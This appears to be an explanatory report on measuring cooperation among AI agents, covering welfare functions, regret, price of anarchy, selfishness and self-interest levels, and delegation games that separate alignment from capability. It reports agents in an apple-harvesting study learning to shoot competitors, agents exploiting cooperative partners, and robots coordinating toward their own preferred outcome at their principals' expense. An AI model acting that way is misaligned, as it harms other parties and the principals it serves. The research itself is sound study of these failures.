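Going to the same concert is an equilibrium whether the players choose Bach or Stravinsky. Bach gives the larger total payoff (5 against 4), while Stravinsky gives more to the worse-off player (2 against 1). Choosing between them with a shared coin toss would give expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which maximise the Nash product. If Row chooses the concert with the larger total and Column chooses the one that is better for the worse-off player, they go to different concerts and both get 0, so neither gains from the mismatch as one player would in the prisoner's dilemma.

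The disagreement has limits because Stastny and colleagues require a reasonable welfare function to be impartial, meaning that swapping the players' names doesn't change the score. If one concert gave the players 15 and 10 and the other gave them 1 and 11, no such function would score the second higher. In a symmetrical version of the game with payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3), a shared fair coin toss is the recommended solution under every impartial function. Disagreement arises in asymmetrical games where several outcomes can each be defended on a reasonable principle.

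The experiments used four repeated games. Two of them, the prisoner's dilemma and a coin-collecting game, are familiar social dilemmas with one obvious cooperative outcome. The other two were the concert game above and a modified coin game. In the modified game, two players move around a grid and can collect a shared coin only by stepping on it together, but it benefits one of them more. Only the player of the matching colour can collect a second coin. Always taking the shared coin maximises the players' total payoff. A rule that also penalises inequality lets the disadvantaged player sometimes take its own coin without retaliation.

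One of the two training methods extends tit-for-tat. The agent learns to cooperate in a way that maximises a chosen welfare function. It also learns how to punish, and switches to punishment when it detects defection. The other method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, has no explicit welfare function. An agent trained with it accounts for how its own behaviour will change what the other agent learns.

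Stastny and colleagues scored each pair of agents on a scale from 0, for failed cooperation, to 1, for the best attainable welfare. They calculated this score for each welfare function in the experiment and kept the highest. Agents trained separately usually still cooperated in the two social dilemmas. In the two bargaining games, their scores dropped mildly when they followed the same welfare function and sharply when they followed different ones.

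In the modified coin game, separately trained versions of the tit-for-tat agent scored 0.82 when both maximised the sum and 0.95 when both also penalised inequality. The score was 0.12 with a sum-maximiser in the first position and an inequality-averse agent in the second, but 0.92 with the positions reversed. The paper doesn't explain the difference. It is probably because the conflict arises only when the inequality-averse agent is the disadvantaged player, since it then takes its private coin and the sum-maximiser punishes this as defection. Stastny and colleagues did observe agents in this game punishing moves that served another impartial welfare function.

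These results show that the failure can happen, but not how common it would be among deployed agents. The researchers discarded some training runs, including ones in the concert game where agents trained to maximise the sum had learned the egalitarian outcome. With the second training method, nearly all the agents in the modified coin game were roughly egalitarian, and the researchers afterwards labelled those slightly closer to the utilitarian outcome "utilitarian". All the agents also fully knew each other's rewards, which real negotiators rarely do.

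### Agents that can change their norm

As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues propose a norm-adaptive policy, which can follow different norms in different circumstances. By their definition, a norm specifies which ways of playing are acceptable, how to detect departures from them and how to punish those departures. Their adaptive version of tit-for-tat starts with one welfare function from a set of acceptable ones. If the other agent's play fits a different function in the set, the policy picks again from the set. It punishes the other agent only if that agent's play fits none of the functions in the set.

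In the modified coin game, an inequality-averse agent and a sum-maximiser together scored 0.12. Replacing the inequality-averse agent with an adaptive one raised the score to 0.69, and replacing the sum-maximiser instead raised it to 0.91. Two adaptive agents also scored 0.91. In the concert game, agents failed to coordinate only when their sets of welfare functions had none in common.

But a flexible agent that accepts either the sum or the inequality-averse rule will end up following the inequality-averse rule whenever its co-player accepts nothing else. A principal who knows this has a reason to send an agent that accepts only the rule that favours the principal. If both principals did this in the concert game, Row would insist on Bach and Column on Stravinsky, and both would get 0.

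Stastny and colleagues argue that no design removes this trade-off entirely. Suppose each agent's policy is part of an equilibrium that favours its own side. When the two meet, neither can get more than it would have got by giving way, because giving way is the best reply to the other's policy. In the concert game, Row therefore gets at most 2 and Column at most 1. An agent that does better against a wide range of stubborn co-players can't be playing its part in such an equilibrium, so it is open to exploitation. Baumann suggests aiming for partial cooperation in these cases, with punishments in proportion to the offence, so that a disagreement about fairness doesn't end cooperation permanently.

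Stastny and colleagues keep the highest of several welfare scores so that agents aren't penalised for following a different reasonable principle. When this method is applied with all three rules, deals A, B and C each score a perfect 1. It can therefore distinguish a deal from a breakdown, but not a lopsided deal from an equal one. Some other tests avoid choosing a welfare rule by labelling certain strategies cooperative in advance, but choosing those labels still involves a judgment about welfare.

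### Who is counted

So far each party has counted once, but a party may be a company or a country. Suppose the second party is a group of ten people, each of whom receives the payoff listed for that party. The sum now favours C, with a total of 49.5, and the worst-off rule still favours C. The Nash product does not depend on the units used, but it does depend on who is counted. When it includes all eleven people, its answer changes to C, which scores about 15.3 million compared with about 6.3 million for B.

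For an agent that acts for a principal, the natural welfare to count is the principal's, with the agent's own score as a stand-in. But an agent can score well, or do what the principal asked, without making the principal better off. In another note to the 1955 paper, Harsanyi allows readers who distrust people's actual preferences to substitute those they would have with perfect information and perfect logic. In a 2026 talk for the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Updates in Cooperative AI*, the computer scientist Tan Zhi Xuan raised a similar concern about software for negotiating and running markets. According to the abstract, such tools need thicker accounts of human values if they are to preserve much of what matters to us. An agent may also strike bargains that give its principal's interests more or less weight than the principal would choose.

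People outside the bargain may also gain or lose. If deal A reduced a neighbour's welfare by 2, its total would fall from 11 to 9 and B would have the higher total. A measure that records only the players' payoffs would leave out this loss, and agents that cooperate well can do outsiders considerable harm.

The agents themselves may also have welfare. A reward in a game doesn't settle whether they do, since it may be only a number that guides training. Harsanyi's way of comparing people, by estimating psychological laws that they all share, would be much harder to apply to a program. Programs can also be copied, and Harsanyi points out that maximising the sum of utilities and maximising their average are equivalent only while the number of individuals is constant. If programs counted, one with a utility of 8 would have a higher average than two copies with 5 each, but a lower sum, and an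 operator could raise the sum by running more copies.

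## How far did a group fall short of the best result?

Once a tester has chosen a welfare function, the most direct way to score a group is to subtract the welfare it reached from the most it could have reached. This difference is the group's welfare regret:

welfare regret = *W*(best outcome) − *W*(outcome reached)

If *W* is the sum of payoffs, mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma has a regret of 6 − 2 = 4, and one-sided defection a regret of 6 − 5 = 1. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) uses the average payoff instead of the sum, which halves these figures.

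The "best result" here means the highest welfare the group can get from any single outcome. Sourbut and colleagues distinguish this from ideal welfare, which adds up what each player would get in its own favourite outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 5 points in its favourite outcome, so the ideal total is 10, but no outcome gives both players 5. If a tester measured regret from 10, two players who cooperated perfectly would appear to fall 4 points short, even though their total of 6 is the highest possible.

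Reaching zero regret can also leave one agent worse off. Sourbut and colleagues give the example of two self-driving cars that each choose between a motorway, worth 6, and a beachfront road, worth 2. If both choose the motorway, they each lose 3 to congestion, and if both choose the beachfront, they each lose 2. The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3. The total is highest, at 8, when the cars take different roads, but the car on the beachfront then gets only 2. Moving from the equilibrium to zero regret is therefore not a Pareto improvement for a single trip. If the cars met every day, they could take turns on the motorway and average 4 each.

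Regret doesn't show who bore the loss. In the prisoner's dilemma, exploiting a partner produces a regret of only 1, so by this measure it's a much smaller failure than mutual defection. If *W* is the payoff of the worst-off player, the order reverses, with a regret of 3 for exploitation and 2 for mutual defection. Regret also depends on the units. If a tester records payoffs in pence instead of pounds, every regret is a hundred times larger, so averaging regrets from different games makes little sense.

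### Putting every game on one scale

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, wanted to average language models' results over four social dilemmas with different payoffs. They rescaled the payoffs so that 0 stands for everyone defecting and 1 for everyone taking the most cooperative action. For a group's total, this gives a normalised score:

score = (*W*(reached) − *W*(all defect)) / (*W*(all cooperate) − *W*(all defect))

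In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the group's score is (total payoff − 2) / 4, so mutual defection scores 0 and mutual cooperation scores 1. When one player exploits the other, the group scores 0.75 even though the victim gets nothing. Scoring each player separately on the same scale reveals the exploitation, because the exploiter scores 2 and the victim scores −0.5.

The 0.75 partly reflects the payoffs chosen for the game. Tewolde and colleagues use a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, where exploitation scores 0.5. Exploitation scores even higher in their trust game. In that game, one player's partner already holds $1 of the player's money and runs a business that multiplies investments by four. The player decides whether to entrust the partner with $4 more, and the partner decides whether to split the proceeds. If the player invests and the partner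 shares, they get 10 each. If the partner instead keeps everything, the player gets 0 and the partner gets 20. Both outcomes total 20, so the group scores a perfect 1 either way.

Quite different histories can also get the same score. Suppose three pairs of players each play four rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, and every pair scores 0.75. In the first pair, one player exploits the other in every round, and they finish with 20 and 0. In the second, the players take turns exploiting each other, and each finishes with 10. In the third, both players cooperate for three rounds and defect in the last, and each also finishes with 10.

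Publishing individual scores alongside the group's would reveal the first pair. Tewolde and colleagues report individual scores for each model, and the averages range from −0.13 to 1.14. No outcome in their four games has a higher total than universal cooperation, so if one agent scores above 1 in a match, another must score below 1.

In other games, universal cooperation isn't the best outcome, so the group's score can exceed 1. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes a three-player game called Too Many Cooks in Prison, in which the total is 0 if everyone defects, 6 if everyone cooperates and 7 if exactly one player defects. With one defector, the group scores 7/6, or about 1.17. If all three cooperate, the group scores 1 but has a regret of 1, because its total is one point below the best possible.

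### Harvesting apples together

A single number is even less informative when a game unfolds over time. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) trained agents by trial and error to collect apples on a shared map. An agent earns a reward for each apple it picks. Apples grow back faster where more apples remain nearby, and a patch picked bare never recovers during that episode. Each agent gains by picking quickly, even though the group would gain if agents held back. Agents can also fire a beam that removes another agent from the game for 25 steps, without directly changing either agent's reward.

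Perolat and colleagues argue that no single number can adequately track such a system, and use four. For *N* agents playing for *T* time steps, where *R*ᵢ is agent *i*'s total reward, they are:

- **efficiency**: the sum of all the *R*ᵢ, divided by *T*
- **equality**: 1 − (the sum of |*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ| over all ordered pairs of agents) / (2*N* × the sum of all the *R*ᵢ)
- **sustainability**: the average time step at which an agent collects a reward, averaged over the agents
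- **peace**: the average number of agents in play, and not in time-out, at each step

The fraction in the equality formula is the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. If one player defects in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs are 5 and 0. The formula counts the difference of 5 twice, once in each order, so the fraction is 10/20 and equality is 0.5. This is the lowest possible value for two players with non-negative payoffs, because equality is 1/*N* when one agent takes everything. Mutual defection and mutual cooperation both get a perfect 1. Efficiency is 6 if neither player defects, 5 if one does and 2 if both do. Sustainability is always 1 because a single round has only one time step, and peace is always 2 because there is no beam, so neither measure distinguishes between the outcomes.

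In the apple game, all four measures were informative. The agents began by moving at random and picking any apples they came across, which left plenty of apples to grow back, and efficiency was close to its peak. Peace rose as they learned that firing the beam brought no benefit. After about 900 training episodes, they had become so good at finding apples that they stripped the map. At the low point, nearly all of them were worse off than when they had moved at random, and together they collected less than half as many apples.

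From about episode 1,500, efficiency and sustainability recovered and eventually rose slightly above their original levels, but peace fell the whole time. The agents had learned to shoot their competitors, first when apples were scarce and later even when they weren't. With fewer agents in play at any moment, the apples had time to grow back. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents' harvesting was much less sustainable. A tester who watched only efficiency and sustainability might have wrongly concluded that the agents had learned restraint.

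Outcomes became much less equal on maps with walled regions and single entrances, where an agent could keep the others out of its territory. The first agent to learn to do this could take most of the rewards for a long time. On a map where one region was richer than the rest, the other agents never caught up.

The four measures have drawbacks too. They often disagree, and ranking two groups then requires weighting the measures, which brings back the choice of a welfare function. Peace only makes sense in a game with something like the beam. Equality depends on where the payoff scale starts, because adding 5 to both players' payoffs turns 5 and 0 into 10 and 5 and raises equality from 0.5 to 0.83. Sustainability depends on when agents collect apples, not how many, so a group that picked only two apples at the very end would score extremely well.

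### What selfish players would lose

A group can get a bad result because the game rewards uncooperative behaviour. Late in training, Perolat and colleagues estimated the rewards agents would receive with and without a policy of using the beam. An agent received more reward by using it, whatever the others did, but the group's average reward was highest when seven of the agents refrained. Any agent that cared only about its own reward therefore had an incentive to use the beam. When interpreting a group's score, it helps to know how strongly the game's rewards discourage cooperation.

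The price of anarchy measures how much welfare a group would lose by settling into its worst equilibrium:

price of anarchy = *W*(best outcome) / *W*(worst equilibrium)

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, define the price of anarchy as the highest possible sum of payoffs divided by the sum in the worst equilibrium. They define the price of stability the same way, but with the best equilibrium instead of the worst. The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, so both are 6/2 = 3. In the concert game, counting only equilibria without randomisation, the price of anarchy is 5/4 = 1.25 and the price of stability is 1.

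Repeating the prisoner's dilemma adds cooperative equilibria but, as Tewolde and colleagues note, doesn't remove permanent defection. If another round is likely enough, the price of stability therefore falls from 3 to 1, while the price of anarchy stays at 3. This gap between the two prices shows that selfish players can now reach a good result but aren't guaranteed to.

The price of anarchy has two serious defects as a measure of difficulty. First, it depends on where the payoff scale's zero is set. Adding 10 to every payoff changes nobody's incentives and leaves the regret from mutual defection at 4, but it lowers the price of anarchy from 3 to 26/22, or about 1.18. Second, it doesn't reflect how tempting defection is. It would still be 3 if exploiting a cooperator yielded 3.01 instead of 5, so that a player gained almost nothing by it. It would also be 3 if exploitation yielded 5.9, which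 is nearly the strongest temptation possible before exploitation produces a higher total than mutual cooperation.

### How much players would have to care

Apt and Schäfer proposed the selfishness level to capture that temptation. Suppose each player values its own payoff plus *α* times the total payoff of the group. The selfishness level is the smallest *α* at which some outcome with the highest total becomes an equilibrium. (They consider only equilibria in which players don't randomise.)

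In the prisoner's dilemma, a player whose partner cooperates values cooperation at 3 + 6*α* and defection at 5 + 5*α*. Cooperation is at least as good once *α* reaches 2. The same answer comes from dividing the player's gain from defecting by the group's loss:

selfishness level = (5 − 3) / (6 − 5) = 2

An *α* of 2 means that a player has to care about its partner's points two-thirds as much as its own, because the group's total includes the player's own payoff. A point for the player counts three times, once directly and twice through the total, while a partner's point counts twice. If exploiting a cooperator gave a player 3.01 points, the selfishness level would be about 0.003, and if it gave 5.9, the level would be 29. Adding a constant to every payoff, or multiplying every payoff by the same positive number, doesn't change the level.

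The selfishness level also depends on group size. In a public goods game, *n* players can contribute to a pot, which is multiplied by *c* and split equally among all players, whether or not they contributed. Apt and Schäfer find a selfishness level of (1 − *c*/*n*)/(*c* − 1) when *n* is at least *c*. With a multiplier of 1.5, this is 1 for three players and 1.7 for ten. Cooperation is harder to sustain in the larger group because each contributor gets back less of what it puts in. The price of anarchy doesn't reflect this difference, since it is 1.5 for both groups.

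For some games no *α* is large enough. Apt and Schäfer show that the selfishness level of a standard tragedy of the commons is infinite. A level of 0 means only that some best outcome is already an equilibrium, which doesn't guarantee that the players will reach it. The Stag Hunt has a selfishness level of 0, but two hunters who doubt each other may still both go after hares.

### How much players would have to share

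Caring is hard to arrange among self-interested agents, and Apt and Schäfer's formula adds value to the game without saying where it comes from. Willis and colleagues ask instead how much of their actual rewards players would have to promise each other to make cooperation worthwhile. In the simplest version, everyone keeps a share *s* of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. With *n* players, agent *i* ends up with:

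*s* × (own reward) + (1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1) × (sum of the others' rewards)

The symmetrical self-interest level is the largest *s* at which cooperation is a player's best choice whatever the others do. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player whose partner cooperates gets 3 by cooperating, because both rewards are 3 and the transfers cancel out. By defecting it gets 5*s*. Cooperation is therefore at least as good if *s* is no more than 3/5, which means that each player must hand over at least 2/5. Transfers of exactly 2/5 turn the game into this:

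| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

Nobody gains by defecting any more, though a player whose partner cooperates earns the same either way. Any larger transfer would make cooperating the better choice. The shares also agree with the selfishness level, since each player's stake in its partner's reward (2/5) is now two-thirds of its stake in its own (3/5).

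With more than two players, equal sharing can make players give away more of their rewards than cooperation requires. Willis and colleagues compare two three-player games in which a defector gains 1 and a cooperator creates 3 for others. In the first game, the 3 is split between both co-players, and in the second, it all goes to the next player in a circle. With equal sharing, players can keep at most 3/5 of their rewards in either game. But in the circle, each player needs to give a share only to the player whose cooperation benefits it, and 1/4 is enough, so everyone keeps 3/4. The general self-interest level is Willis and colleagues' term for the highest share that every player can keep under the best such arrangement.

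The difference grows with the size of the group. In a circle of ten, players can still keep 3/4, but they can keep only 1/4 if each cooperator's benefit is spread over all nine others. So two social dilemmas with the same number of players and the same total benefit from cooperating may differ greatly in how hard they are to resolve.

This approach assumes that players value rewards in a common currency and can make binding promises. It doesn't account for fairness, as Willis and colleagues acknowledge, because its only goal is the highest total reward. Players also won't always want to make such promises. In the game of Chicken, where a player does best by defecting if the other cooperates, someone who expects the other to cooperate has no reason to offer anything.

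### Comparing results from different games

The price of anarchy, the selfishness level and the self-interest levels depend only on the game, not on who plays it. They can show whether two scores were equally hard to achieve, but they can't be used to score agents. The table gives two of them for the four dilemmas in *CoopEval*. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller gets that amount. Otherwise, the seller who named the lower price gets that price plus 2, and the other gets the lower price minus 2. The public goods game has three players and a multiplier of 1.5.

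| Game | Best total | Equilibrium total | Price of anarchy | Selfishness level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (3, 2, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 10 | 4 | 2.5 | 1/2 |
| Trust game | 20 | 8 | 2.5 | 1/3 |
| Public goods game | 4.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |

The two measures give nearly opposite impressions. Relative to the best total, selfish players lose least in the public goods game, but they would have to care most about the group to avoid that loss. Apt and Schäfer prove that a game can combine any positive selfishness level with any price of stability above 1, so the size of the loss and the strength of the temptation to act selfishly are separate properties. The temptation seems more relevant for judging how impressive a normalised score of 0.8 is.

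But the trust game shows how a low selfishness level can mislead. Its level is 1/3, the weight on the total at which the investor is willing to hand over everything and let the partner keep it all. The game looks easy only because that outcome, with payoffs of 0 and 20, has the same total as 10 and 10, which is the highest possible. No weight on the total, however large, would make sharing an equilibrium, because the partner doesn't change the total by keeping the money.

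These figures also don't account for what a particular agent finds difficult. The prisoner's dilemma ties for the highest selfishness level in the table, yet Tewolde and colleagues report that language models did best in it. They suspect that its simplicity or its frequent appearance in training text may explain this. It seems safer to use the measures to group similar games than to adjust scores by a formula.

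### When nobody knows the best outcome

These measures are all easy to calculate for a game with four possible outcomes, but they become harder as players are added. Regret, the price of anarchy and the selfishness level all require the tester to know the best outcome. The price of anarchy also requires knowing the equilibria, and the selfishness level requires knowing the players' incentives to deviate. Ten players with two options each have 1,024 possible outcomes, and thirty have more than a billion. The number of incentive conditions in Willis and colleagues' method for finding the smallest transfers grows similarly, from 5,120 for ten players to over ten million for twenty.

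To find the best result in a game played over many steps, the tester would have to search over whole strategies. Perolat and colleagues show the optimal route for a lone agent on a small map, but they describe the groups with their four measures, which can be calculated from just a record of what happened. The best result is even harder to find for negotiations in ordinary language, because the parties may not reveal their payoffs and the best deal may include something nobody thought to mention, such as a tenant's offer to repaint the flat in return for a lower rent.

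When the best possible outcome is unknown, testers can use the best one found so far, but this gives only a lower limit on regret. If the highest known total in the prisoner's dilemma were 5, mutual defection would appear to have a regret of 3 instead of 4, and an exploiter and its victim would appear to have no regret. If testers later found the better outcome, they would have to recalculate every score. They can calculate the normalised score without knowing the best outcome, but they must decide in advance which actions count as cooperating, and that may be no easier in a free-form negotiation.

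## When people lose out, did cooperation or alignment fail?

The scores so far all use the players' own payoffs. When an agent acts for someone else, the payoff that matters is that person's, and the agent's preferences may differ from theirs. Sourbut and colleagues model this as a delegation game. Each principal has one agent, only the agents act, and every outcome has one set of payoffs for the agents and another for the principals. If the principals do badly, the agents may have failed to work together, or may have worked together towards outcomes the principals don't want.

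### One loss, two causes

Two bands of hunter-gatherers share all their food, and each sends out a robot that can hunt mammoth or gather fruit. If both robots hunt, they catch a mammoth and the day is worth 10 to each band. If both gather, the day is worth 2. If only one hunts, it catches nothing and the day is worth 1.

Suppose the robots have exactly the same preferences as the bands. It is an equilibrium for both robots to hunt, but also for both to gather, because a robot that switches to hunting alone lowers the result from 2 to 1. If each robot expects the other to gather, the bands end up with 2 instead of 10, an average welfare regret of 8.

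Now suppose the robots prefer fruit, so that it is worth 10 to them if both gather and 2 if both hunt. They coordinate perfectly and get their own best outcome, but the bands again get 2 and lose the same 8.

These cases need different fixes, but they look the same to anyone who sees only the baskets of fruit. A radio would probably be enough for robots that share the bands' preferences, just as an announcement is enough in the Stag Hunt, but robots that prefer fruit would use the radio to agree on fruit.

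Sourbut and colleagues call a failure between an agent and its principal a control problem, and a failure among the agents a cooperation problem. Either can come from differing preferences or from lack of skill, so they use four measures, each from 0 to 1.

| Measure | What it compares | What a score of 1 means |
|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment | An agent's preferences and its principal's | They are identical |
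| Individual capability | What an agent gets and what it could have got, given the others' play | It makes the best possible reply |
| Collective alignment | The preferences of all the agents | They are identical |
| Collective capability | The agents' welfare, their worst equilibrium and their best outcome | They reach the best outcome |

### Why an aligned agent may not be a cooperative one

In AI safety, "alignment" usually means that a system acts on human intentions and values, which is closest to individual alignment. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (2025) points out that multi-agent researchers have begun to use it to mean agreement among the agents' own objectives. The robots that prefer fruit are perfectly aligned in this newer sense, even though AI safety researchers would usually call them badly aligned.

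Cooperative intelligence is closer to collective capability, though collective capability describes a group rather than a single agent. Cooperative intelligence concerns how well agents overcome their differences, whatever they want. The fruit-loving robots, for example, have a lot of cooperative intelligence but don't help the bands.

The prisoner's dilemma is the opposite case. Two agents that share their principals' preferences exactly and reason perfectly will both defect. Sourbut and colleagues prove that, with suitable payoffs, the principals' loss can be almost as large as the gap between the best and worst conceivable results. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues more generally that a system can meet its specification perfectly and still take part in harmful collective dynamics.

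Agents can also lose out when they want nearly the same thing. If the sellers in the traveler's dilemma can name any price from 2 to 100 instead of 2 to 5, their payoffs still never differ by more than 4. They therefore agree about almost everything, but the only equilibrium is still for both to name 2. Sourbut and colleagues show that as the range of prices grows, collective alignment approaches 1 while the loss approaches the maximum.

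### What the measures have to satisfy

Sourbut and colleagues set five requirements before choosing their formulas:

- The four measures can take any combination of values.
- Individual alignment is 1 only when preferences are identical, and 0 only when they are exactly opposite. Collective alignment is 1 only when everyone's preferences are identical.
- Agents with perfect capabilities achieve their own highest welfare. If each is also perfectly aligned with its principal, the principals achieve theirs.
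- When players are perfectly aligned with each other, one outcome gives all of them their favourite result.
- Writing the same preferences in different units doesn't change the individual measures. The collective measures stay the same as long as the ranking of outcomes by welfare does.

Alignment can vary independently of capability because alignment is a property of the game, while capability is how well the agents play it. A tester can change what the principals want while holding the agents' skill fixed, or change the agents' skill without changing what the principals want.

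Individual and collective capability are harder to separate. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player whose partner cooperates gets 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. Judged on that round alone, two players who both cooperate have an individual capability of 0 and a collective capability of 1. Both measures can be high in this game only if individual capability describes how agents play for themselves and collective capability describes how they play together. Sourbut and colleagues separate these two kinds of observation when they estimate the measures from data.

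### How to compare two sets of preferences

The units and zero point of a utility scale are arbitrary, so the difference between an agent's payoffs and its principal's is meaningless until both are on a standard scale. Sourbut and colleagues standardize each set of payoffs by subtracting a central value, then dividing by a measure of how large the resulting numbers are.

They show this with the two self-driving cars that choose between a motorway and a beachfront road. The passengers, here called Row and Column, have their own payoffs.

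| Route of each car | Payoffs of Row's car and Column's car | Payoffs of Row and Column |
|---|---|---|
| Both take the motorway | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Row's takes the motorway, Column's the beachfront | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Row's takes the beachfront, Column's the motorway | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Both take the beachfront | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Row's car has payoffs of 3, 6, 2 and 0. Subtracting the midpoint between the highest and lowest, which is 3, leaves 0, 3, −1 and −3. Dividing by the largest of these, ignoring signs, gives 0, 1, −1/3 and −1. The same steps turn Row's own payoffs into −1, 0, 1 and 0. The widest gap between the two lists is 4/3, and it comes from the outcome Row likes best, a quiet drive along the beach while Column's car takes the motorway. Individual alignment is then:

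individual alignment = 1 − (distance between the standardised payoffs) / 2

The distance can't exceed 2, so halving it keeps the score between 0 and 1. Row's car scores 1/3. Column's car scores 5/6, because its widest gap is only 1/3.

For collective alignment, Sourbut and colleagues imagine an agent that cares only about the group's welfare and measure how far each real agent is from it. Agents with larger payoffs count for more in the average. The cars have payoffs of equal size, each is 2/3 away from the imaginary agent, and their collective alignment is 1/3. (There's no halving in this formula.)

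These scores depend on the choice of central value and distance measure. With the mean as the central value and straight-line distance, which Sourbut and colleagues use in their experiments, the two cars score about 0.24 and 0.90 instead of 0.33 and 0.83. Using the widest gap as the distance simplifies the arithmetic but breaks one of the five requirements. For standardised payoffs of −1, 0 and 1, it gives an alignment of 0 with both their exact opposite (1, 0 and −1) and a different set of payoffs (1, 1 and −1). Straight-line distance avoids this problem. Two alignment scores are comparable only if the testers used the same central value and distance measure.

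### How much the principals can lose

The main theorem limits the principals' average welfare regret:

principals' regret ≤ *r* × (agents' regret) + misalignment + miscalibration

The number *r* converts the agents' units into the principals'. The agents' regret has a limit of its own, where *C* is their collective capability:

agents' regret ≤ [*W*(worst equilibrium) − *W*(worst near-equilibrium)] + (1 − *C*) × [*W*(best) − *W*(worst equilibrium)]

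In a near-equilibrium, each agent's play falls short of its best reply by no more than its individual capability allows. The first bracket is therefore the loss from individual mistakes, and the rest is the loss from failing to do better than self-interested players might. For the cars, the total is 6 in the worst equilibrium and 8 in the best outcome. Suppose their individual capabilities are 0.9 and 0.7 and their collective capability is 0.5. Mistakes of that size don't lower the worst-case total here, so the first bracket is 0 and the cars' regret is at most 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.

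In other games, small mistakes are ruinous. Sourbut and colleagues can construct such a game however close to perfect each agent's reply is required to be. Every true equilibrium of the game is ideal, but agents whose replies are only slightly imperfect end up with almost the worst possible welfare.

The misalignment term, for *n* principals, is:

misalignment = (4*K*/*n*) × the sum of *M*ᵢ × (1 − *A*ᵢ)

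*A*ᵢ is the individual alignment of agent *i*. Principal *i*'s payoffs were divided by *M*ᵢ to standardise them. *M*ᵢ is larger when the principal has more at stake, so a misaligned agent can do more damage in that case. *K* is a constant that depends on the choice of distance.

In the hunting example, the robots that share the bands' preferences have no misalignment and a regret of 8, so the limit is 8, exactly what the bands lose. For the robots that prefer fruit, individual alignment by straight-line distance is about 0.25, and the misalignment term is about 22.6. The bands lose 8 and could not have lost more than 9 in any outcome, so the inequality is true here but uninformative.

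Even when the agents' regret is small, the principals' regret can vary widely. If the cars' expected total is 7, one short of their best, the passengers may fall short of their own best by as little as 0.875 or as much as 4.5.

### Perfect agents, imperfect result

Sourbut and colleagues proved that perfectly cooperative agents that are perfectly aligned with their principals produce a Pareto-optimal outcome for the principals, but they could not prove that this outcome is the principals' best.

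If the agents are at the outcome with their highest combined payoff, no other outcome can be better for one principal and no worse for the rest. Each aligned agent would rank such an outcome as its principal does, so the agents' combined payoff would be higher there, which contradicts the assumption. This proof doesn't cover trades in which one principal gains and another loses. The agents settle those trades by adding up their own payoffs, and their units may not match the principals'.

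Deals A (10, 1), B (6, 4) and C (4.5, 4.5) from the discussion of welfare functions show the effect. Suppose both agents have exactly their principals' preferences, but the second agent's payoffs are ten times as large as its principal's. That agent is still perfectly aligned, because multiplying its payoffs by ten doesn't change its preferences. As with the earlier change of units, C now has the highest total for the agents, so they choose it if they cooperate perfectly. Their principals then get a total of 9, but would have got 11 from A.

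Sourbut and colleagues describe this in terms of the ratio between the size of each principal's payoffs and the size of its agent's. In the example the ratios are 1 and 1/10. When all the ratios are equal, the agents weight the parties as the principals' welfare function does, and the miscalibration term disappears. It can also disappear when the agents are perfectly aligned with each other, since there are then no trades to settle. Otherwise the term is:

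miscalibration = (1/*n*) × the sum of (*M*ᵢ − *r* × *m*ᵢ) × *g*ᵢ

Here *m*ᵢ is the size of agent *i*'s payoffs, and *g*ᵢ is how much higher agent *i*'s standardised payoff would be at the principals' best outcome than at the one the agents reached.

The weights used to define a program's "welfare" needn't refer to anything the program feels. They can come from a principal's instructions or from the rate at which one good trades for another, or they can be inferred from a bargain. Agents that choose deal B when A and C are available act as though a unit for the second party were worth more than a unit for the first. Whether that is a miscalibration depends on the welfare function chosen for the principals. Someone who prefers the Nash product to the sum would say that these agents chose correctly.

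### What the simulations add

Sourbut and colleagues also generated random delegation games, each with about ten outcomes. They varied one measure at a time while holding the other three at 0.9, with 25 games at each value. The principals' average welfare rose with each of the four measures. Alignment made more difference than capability, which the researchers attributed to small games being easy to coordinate in. Low collective alignment also limited the principals' welfare when the other measures were nearly perfect.

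They repeated the exercise with games of about 10, 100 and 1,000 outcomes and with the other measures fixed at values from 0 to 1. The general pattern held, but the theoretical limits were looser in the larger games and when the other measures were low. In separate simulations of 100,000 games, the agents could weight the principals unequally. The principals could then lose welfare even when the agents had no regret and no misalignment.

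These results are more a check on the mathematics than evidence about real agents. The program selected the outcomes that fitted a given level of capability and averaged the principals' welfare over them, so no agents learned, negotiated or made mistakes. It also left out randomised strategies, because no known method finds all the relevant ones in large games.

### Estimating the measures from limited data

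In practice a tester would see only some of the outcomes. Sourbut and colleagues assume that each observation includes the payoffs of every agent and principal. The tester can then estimate alignment fairly easily by standardising the payoffs in the sample. Capability is much harder to estimate, because the tester has to compare what the agents did with what they could have done, and agents of fixed ability may never produce the better outcomes.

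Their solution requires payoffs that are never negative and observations of the agents acting both alone and together. From a large enough sample, the tester can then calculate an upper limit:

collective capability ≤ (lowest welfare observed) / (highest welfare observed)

This limit can be far too high. If the two cars sometimes both take the motorway and sometimes take different roads, their totals range from 6 to 8 and the limit is 0.75. Their actual collective capability is 0, because their worst outcome is no better than the worst equilibrium. Sourbut and colleagues tried the estimates on samples from 100 random games, ranging from 10 to 10,000 outcomes, and confirmed that alignment was far easier to infer than capability.

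The largest obstacle to using any of this on a deployed agent is that it requires knowing everyone's payoffs. A language model doesn't come with a list of utilities, and its behavior may be too inconsistent for any list to describe. People usually can't list their own utilities either.

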